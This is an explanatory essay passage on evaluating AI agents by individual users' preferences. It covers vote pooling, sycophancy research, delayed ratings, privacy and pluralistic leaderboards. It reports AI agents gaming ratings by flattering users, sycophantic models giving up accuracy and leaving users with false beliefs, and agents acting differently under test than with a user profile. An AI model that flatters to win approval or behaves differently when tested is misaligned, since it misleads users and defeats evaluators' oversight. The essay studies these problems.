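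### Borrowing votes from similar people

Few people will give 540 votes. On *3D Arena* (2025), a site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects, the median user gave 8, and only 3.7% gave more than 50. A personal ranking therefore has to be based partly on other people's votes.

The simplest way is to start from a model's overall win rate and move part of the way towards the user's own:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{overall} + w\,(\text{own} - \text{overall}), \qquad w = \frac{d^2}{d^2+\sigma^2}$$

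Here $d$ is how far one person's true win rate typically is from the overall rate. If $d$ is 0.05, a user's own 59 votes get a weight of about 6%. If $d$ is 0.10, they get 19%. Either way, most of her personal ranking comes from other people's votes.

Pooling works better if users fall into a few types. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) calculates each item's wins minus losses for each user, groups users with similar results, and fits one Bradley–Terry ranking to each group. By the earlier calculation, 27 people of the same type could supply 540 votes by giving 20 each.

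A new user then needs only enough votes to show her type. Suppose there are two types, and the site shows her pairs of agents on which the two types disagree. If people choose their own type's favourite 70% of the time, 15 votes will place her correctly with 95% probability. If they choose it 60% of the time, she needs about 65. More types would require more votes, and a user who fits none of them would get a ranking that reflects other people's preferences instead of her own.

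Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, prove a more general result, in which each user's preferences are a mixture of a few shared tastes. If each person's ranking is learned separately, the number of comparisons needed per person grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. If comparisons are pooled across users, and there are many more users than items, that number hardly depends on the number of items, apart from logarithmic factors. Pooling could therefore save a great many comparisons when ranking thousands of films, but only a modest number when ranking 20 agents, where the logarithmic factors matter more.

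Sites can also pool votes by task. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimate that a stable ranking for one category of prompt takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. They trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and predict a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models. Its combined predictions for 100 to 250 prompts gave a ranking close to the one from actual votes in two large categories, Chinese and maths. A user could therefore get a leaderboard from her past prompts without voting. But two people who ask the same questions would get the same leaderboard, even if one prefers brief answers and the other long ones.

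Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict users' ratings from the topics and style of their queries. They trained the system on 97 users and tested it on the other 18. Compared with giving everyone the average rating, it reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. However, they chose the network designs that had the lowest error on those same 18 users, so the improvement is probably overstated and the designs need to be tested on new users.

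*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) ranks models according to preference criteria. This reduces the need for votes but makes the ranking depend on a model's judgment of how well each answer meets the criteria. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) keeps a single ranking designed to represent groups with different preferences.

### When every vote takes two runs

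A chatbot answers in seconds, but an agent may work for an hour. Each comparison takes two runs, so ranking 20 agents with 540 votes would take 1,080 runs. The user also has to inspect the results. The DevAI experts spent about seven minutes on each piece of work, and at that rate she would need 126 hours to inspect all 1,080. If the agents book trips or edit files, each also needs its own copy of her accounts, so that one agent's changes don't affect the next.

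A user can save runs by having several agents attempt the same task and comparing every pair of results. Five agents on 20 tasks make 100 runs and 200 comparisons, which would take 400 runs if each comparison used new ones. These 200 comparisons provide less information than 200 independent ones, because one unlucky run can lose all four of its comparisons.

The agents may also change before she finishes. When OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in 2023, LMSYS rated the two 49 points apart, though changes in who was voting may explain part of the gap. Bradley–Terry assumes that each agent's strength is fixed, so a ranking built over months could combine results from different versions of an agent as if they were the same.

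The user needs much less time if she chooses two candidates from general benchmarks and compares only those. The arithmetic is the same as for telling two types of user apart. If she would prefer one agent's work 70% of the time, 15 comparisons will identify that agent with 95% probability and take about three and a half hours. At 60%, she needs about 65 comparisons and 15 hours.

The best systems may be closer than that. Moondra and colleagues report that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on the Arena leaderboard in May 2026. By the Elo formula, the first would beat the fiftieth 57% of the time (the researchers give 53%), and a user with average tastes would need about 135 comparisons to tell which was better. But if neither agent has a clear lead after 65 comparisons, the user probably has no strong preference and can reasonably choose the cheaper one.

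## Should evaluation move from general benchmarks to individual users?

If comparing just two agents can take one person several hours, personal evaluation has to offer a good deal in return. Gârbacea and colleagues think it does, and call for benchmarks that rank models by individual need. The argument for such a shift has five premises:

1. People differ in what serves them.
2. These differences change which agent is best for them.
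3. Evaluators can measure the differences at an acceptable cost.
4. What a user prefers is what evaluation should measure.
5. The gain outweighs the loss of a common standard.

Replacing general benchmarks requires all five. Adding personal tests alongside them doesn't require the fifth, because the common standard stays in place.

### When different tastes call for different agents

Users share many requirements. Nobody wants a ticket for the wrong day, and in the PRISM conversations one chatbot answer was often better for almost anyone. Users differ on other choices, such as whether to take the cheapest train or the one with the fewest changes. Personal tests therefore matter most for these choices, once an agent has met the shared requirements.

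People with different tastes don't always need different agents. If one agent can write both short and long reports, people who disagree about length can all use it with different settings. In the earlier example with three users, agent A scored 70 for everyone, while agent B scored 85, 80 and 30. Letting each user choose between them raises the average score from 70 to 78. But if B's developer fixed the problems that lowered the third user's score, B might be best for all three, and they would no longer need separate rankings.

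Some evidence suggests that the best model depends on the user. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote benchmark prompts to suit different personas and compared four pairs of related models. On several qualities other than correctness, the favoured model changed with the form of the prompt. The evidence is modest because each model answered each prompt only once and the personas were not real users. The votes of individual Arena users add little, because most of them voted too rarely.

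Users can compare agents themselves in a reasonable amount of time only if there are few agents and the differences between them are fairly large. Personalised judges and simulated users take less of a person's time, but neither reproduces one person's taste well. Companies could also use data they already collect, such as ratings, rephrased requests and the length of conversations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these signals may reflect immediate satisfaction and diverge from what users say they want to achieve.

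### How an agent can win by flattery

Suppose the traveller has picked a connection with four minutes to change trains and asks two agents to check her plan. One praises it, and the other warns that she will probably miss the second train. If she rates them immediately, the first agent may well score higher, although the warning was more useful. This is a form of gaming, because flattery raises the agent's score without helping her.

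Individual evaluation is especially vulnerable to flattery, because an agent that serves one person can learn what she likes to hear. A crowd of voters won't all want to hear the same thing, and praise has no effect on a program that checks the timetable. The user's own verdicts are also the reference labels, so there is no separate standard for detecting when flattery has influenced them.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement and flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Yet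 across the experiments, people rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic models more. In another experiment, changing the tone from warm to neutral did not significantly affect how people judged the conflict, so the agreement itself seems to have influenced them.

An agent that knows its user might flatter more effectively. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models for this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They wanted to separate emotional agreement, such as warmth and validation, from independence of judgement. They created 500 personas from random combinations of traits such as age, education and personality. Each model replied to the same messages with and without a persona, and GPT-4o mini chose which of the two replies showed more of a given quality.

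| How often the reply with a persona showed more of each quality (50% = no difference) | Personal advice | Moral judgement | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 65.8% | 63.8% | |
| Hedges or defers | 70.0% | 68.3% | |
| Accepts the user's view of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% | |
| Open to the user's opinion | | | 70.4% |

Emotional agreement rose for both advice and moral judgement, but the effect on independence varied. With a persona, models were more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem when giving advice, but more open to the user's opinion in debates. Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role, as an adviser in the first case and a peer in the second. The advice result may have a simpler cause. The researchers had removed the backstory from those questions, so the persona was the model's only source of personal details on which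 to base a challenge.

They also had two copies of one model argue for ten rounds. Telling the defending copy about its opponent's persona did not make it give in significantly more often. When the opponent also used invented personal experiences in its arguments, the odds of the defender giving in were about 2.4 times as high. In a similar test, the defender had to support a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against an immediate preference, such as extreme workouts, and the odds of giving in were about 4.6 times as high. These results are evidence about the effect of personal arguments more than about the effect of stored profiles. Giving in on a debatable question isn't necessarily a mistake, and on factual questions personalisation did not systematically make the models more sycophantic. All the users were simulated.

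Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared people's ratings of a model with its accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4 mini different instructions and then challenged its answers repeatedly. After the challenges, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, they rated the accurate one 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. In a second study, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise emails, and the final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

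Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree. Their results therefore don't prove that people prefer wrong answers.

Heavy flattery may also bring no extra reward. Users did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found affirming replies warmer than critical ones, but warmth mostly declined once replies became sycophantic. For conflicts in personal relationships, it rose again at the most extreme level. The moderate agreement that models already show by default may therefore be a greater risk to personal evaluation than heavy flattery.

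### Asking the user later

Supporters of personal evaluation can reply that it should measure a user's considered goals instead of her immediate approval. The traveller could rate the agents after her journey, when she knows whether she caught the train. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) cites research in psychology and behavioural economics showing that people's judgements in the moment can differ systematically from those they make after reflection or after living with the results.

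Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the difference by training small Llama models as shopping assistants. A simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The customer's true benefit was

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

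In one case, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings answered that two of them did, so a customer who trusted that answer would end up with a benefit of −1. A model trained on ratings given after the customer had learned something about the outcome answered that none was suitable, which leaves a customer who buys nothing with a benefit of 0. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but the true benefit became negative, while training on the later ratings raised both. In a follow-up study, real participants also did better with the model trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it.

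Later ratings help only if the user finds out what went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, and these users often expressed regret. But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, and most of these users kept believing them. Asking them to rate the conversation again a month later might not change their ratings. The study didn't test how the same users would have rated a different reply, so it doesn't prove that they liked the harmful part.

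It is also unclear when to ask. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how far a person still supports what happened, given her preferences at a later time $T$, so the answer can depend on which $T$ is chosen. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change significantly over months, so a later judgement may reflect a new goal instead of a better understanding of the old one. Someone whose agent booked her a cheap, slow train when she was a student may regret the choice after getting a well-paid job, even though the agent served her well at the time.

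One way to address this is for the user to state her goal before the evaluation. A student who wants to pass an exam may still be annoyed when an agent gives her hints instead of answers. Her exam result is a better measure of the agent's help than her annoyance, and she chose the goal herself. Many choices have no such outcome. If she prefers a friendlier tone, her preference is probably all there is to measure. The fourth premise therefore holds for matters of taste, but not where facts or later results can show that a user's first impression was wrong.

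### What a common test provides

If one user's agent scores 80 on her spreadsheets and another's scores 70 on his travel bookings, the gap may come from the tasks, the users' standards or the agents. A general benchmark rules out the first two because it gives both agents the same tasks and grades them by the same standard.

Other researchers can also repeat a shared test and find its faults. Outsiders found the exploitable flaws in nine popular agent benchmarks because they could inspect the tests. A test based on one person's emails and tastes is much harder to check.

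Shared tests also help the public hold developers to account. The evidence that a customer-service agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English came from giving different groups the same tasks. If each customer had received only a private score, people could easily have missed the pattern.

Finally, an agent can harm people other than its user. Suppose a manager wants an agent that will read a colleague's private messages. An agent that does so may get a perfect score from the manager, because $V_u(A)$ measures only what the manager counts as success. A user may reasonably waive a safeguard that protects only herself, such as a confirmation before a small purchase, but the manager can't waive the colleague's privacy. Safety requirements that protect others therefore need a standard that no individual user controls.

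Defenders of personal evaluation can reply that a single average hides the people an agent serves badly. This is a good objection to publishing only the average, but a benchmark could give the same tasks to a varied panel of users and publish the spread of their scores. Publishing the spread would keep much of the comparability between agents and still show, for example, that one of them fails a third of users.

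### Privacy

An agent judge has to store information about a person to judge on that person's behalf. You et al. warn that a judge's memory may contain personal information, earlier verdicts and personalised criteria, and that reusing these can leak sensitive records. Even the criteria alone can reveal private facts. For example, a rule to reject hotels without step-free access suggests a disability, and a rule never to book travel on Saturdays may suggest a religion.

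A judge can also apply a stored standard in the wrong setting. The traveller's employer may require the cheapest acceptable hotel for work trips, but she may not want a judge to mark down an expensive one for her honeymoon. Old verdicts can be just as misleading after her needs change. You et al. call for rules on what data a judge may store, for how long, who can access them, when the judge must delete them and whether it may reuse them in other cases.

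Such rules limit how far outsiders can check a personal ranking. Nobody else can repeat the evaluation unless the traveller shares her records, and sharing them gives up the privacy the rules are meant to protect.

### A shared ranking with room for minorities

The aim of the single ranking in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* is to put at least one suitable model near the top for every sizeable group. The researchers use a condition called local stability. Let $W_k$ be the top $k$ models. This shortlist is locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside it,

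$$\Pr_{i}\big[\,a \text{ beats every model in } W_k \text{ for user } i\,\big] \le \frac{1}{k}$$

In other words, at most one user in $k$ may prefer the same excluded model to every model on the shortlist. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every $k$.

Suppose 60% of users rank six models from A to F and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. A first place earns five points and a last place earns none:

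| Model | Place for the 60% | Place for the 40% | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| F | 6 | 1 | 2.0 |

The minority's favourite, F, comes last by average score, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the same order. A top two of A and B is stable because only 40% of users prefer F to both, which is below the 50% limit. For a top three the limit is 33%, so the same 40% make A, B and C unstable, and F must be included. The order A, B, F passes because it includes every user's favourite.

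Adding up votes on pairs of models can't reveal this problem. In another population from the paper, A beats B, B beats C and so on by the same 60 to 40 margins, but every user's favourite is A, B or C, so the ordinary shortlist would suit that population perfectly. Telling the two populations apart requires several votes from each user.

To try the idea on more realistic data, the researchers simulated users from LMArena votes on 20 models, with each group of users based on one category of prompts. When users within a group largely agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the condition for the top four and the top five. Both of the researchers' methods satisfied it for every $k$. In one run, the first method used 39,080 simulated users with a median of 24 comparisons each, and the second used 74,150 with a median of 5.

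The proof guarantees much less than these results show. For a shortlist of $k$ models, it limits the share of dissatisfied users only to about $16/k$, which is more than 100% for a top ten. The methods also have to choose which models each user compares, so they can't simply process old votes. The theory also assumes that a user shown the same two models always prefers the same one, but people in the ChatGPT memory study often changed their minds within three days.

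With a stable ranking, people wouldn't have to hand over a detailed profile, but each user would still have to try a few models on the shortlist to find the one that suits her. Flattery would also remain a problem. If 40% of users love a model because it flatters them, that model moves up the ranking.

### Three designs

A developer or public body could use general tests alone, let users choose among agents that meet a general minimum, or leave the whole evaluation to each user.

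| | General tests only | General minimum, then personal fit | Fully individual evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the traveller chooses | Takes the agent with the best public score | Compares a few agents that passed the public tests | Tests agents on her own tasks by her own standards |
| Can others repeat the test? | Yes | Yes, for the minimum | Only if she shares her data |
| Protection for other people | Depends on the public tests | Depends on the public tests | Depends on her |
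| Unusual needs | The average can hide them | She can choose for them among agents that pass | She can choose for them freely |
| Reward for flattery | Low if programs check the results | Limited to agents that pass | High unless she rates later outcomes |
| Personal data | None | Some | A lot |

General tests are enough when success is the same for everyone, as with correcting a customer's address. Fully individual evaluation is reasonable when only the user bears the consequences and taste is most of what matters, as with an agent that helps her write a diary. For most agents that spend money or act on other people's data, the middle design is the best of the three. In symbols, the user chooses the agent with the highest personal score $V_u(A)$, provided that

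$$G_j(A) \ge m_j \quad \text{for every shared requirement } j$$

where $G_j(A)$ is the agent's score on a common test and $m_j$ is the minimum.

The minimum must be a separate threshold, not one part of an average. Suppose one agent scores 95 with the user and 60 on a test of honesty, and another scores 75 on both. The first has the higher average, 77.5 against 75, because its high score with the user offsets its lower honesty score. A minimum of 70 for honesty would exclude the first agent.

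Somebody still has to decide what the minimum standard includes. It should cover basic competence, truthfulness and avoiding harm to others, and leave the rest to the user. If it included matters of taste, such as answer length, it would impose the majority's preferences on everyone.

An agent must also behave the same way in the common tests as it does in everyday use. It may resist pressure when it knows nothing about its user but become more accommodating once it has a profile, as the models did in Kelley and Riedl's debates. Testers should therefore repeat the common tests with a range of invented profiles and include users who push hard for agreement.
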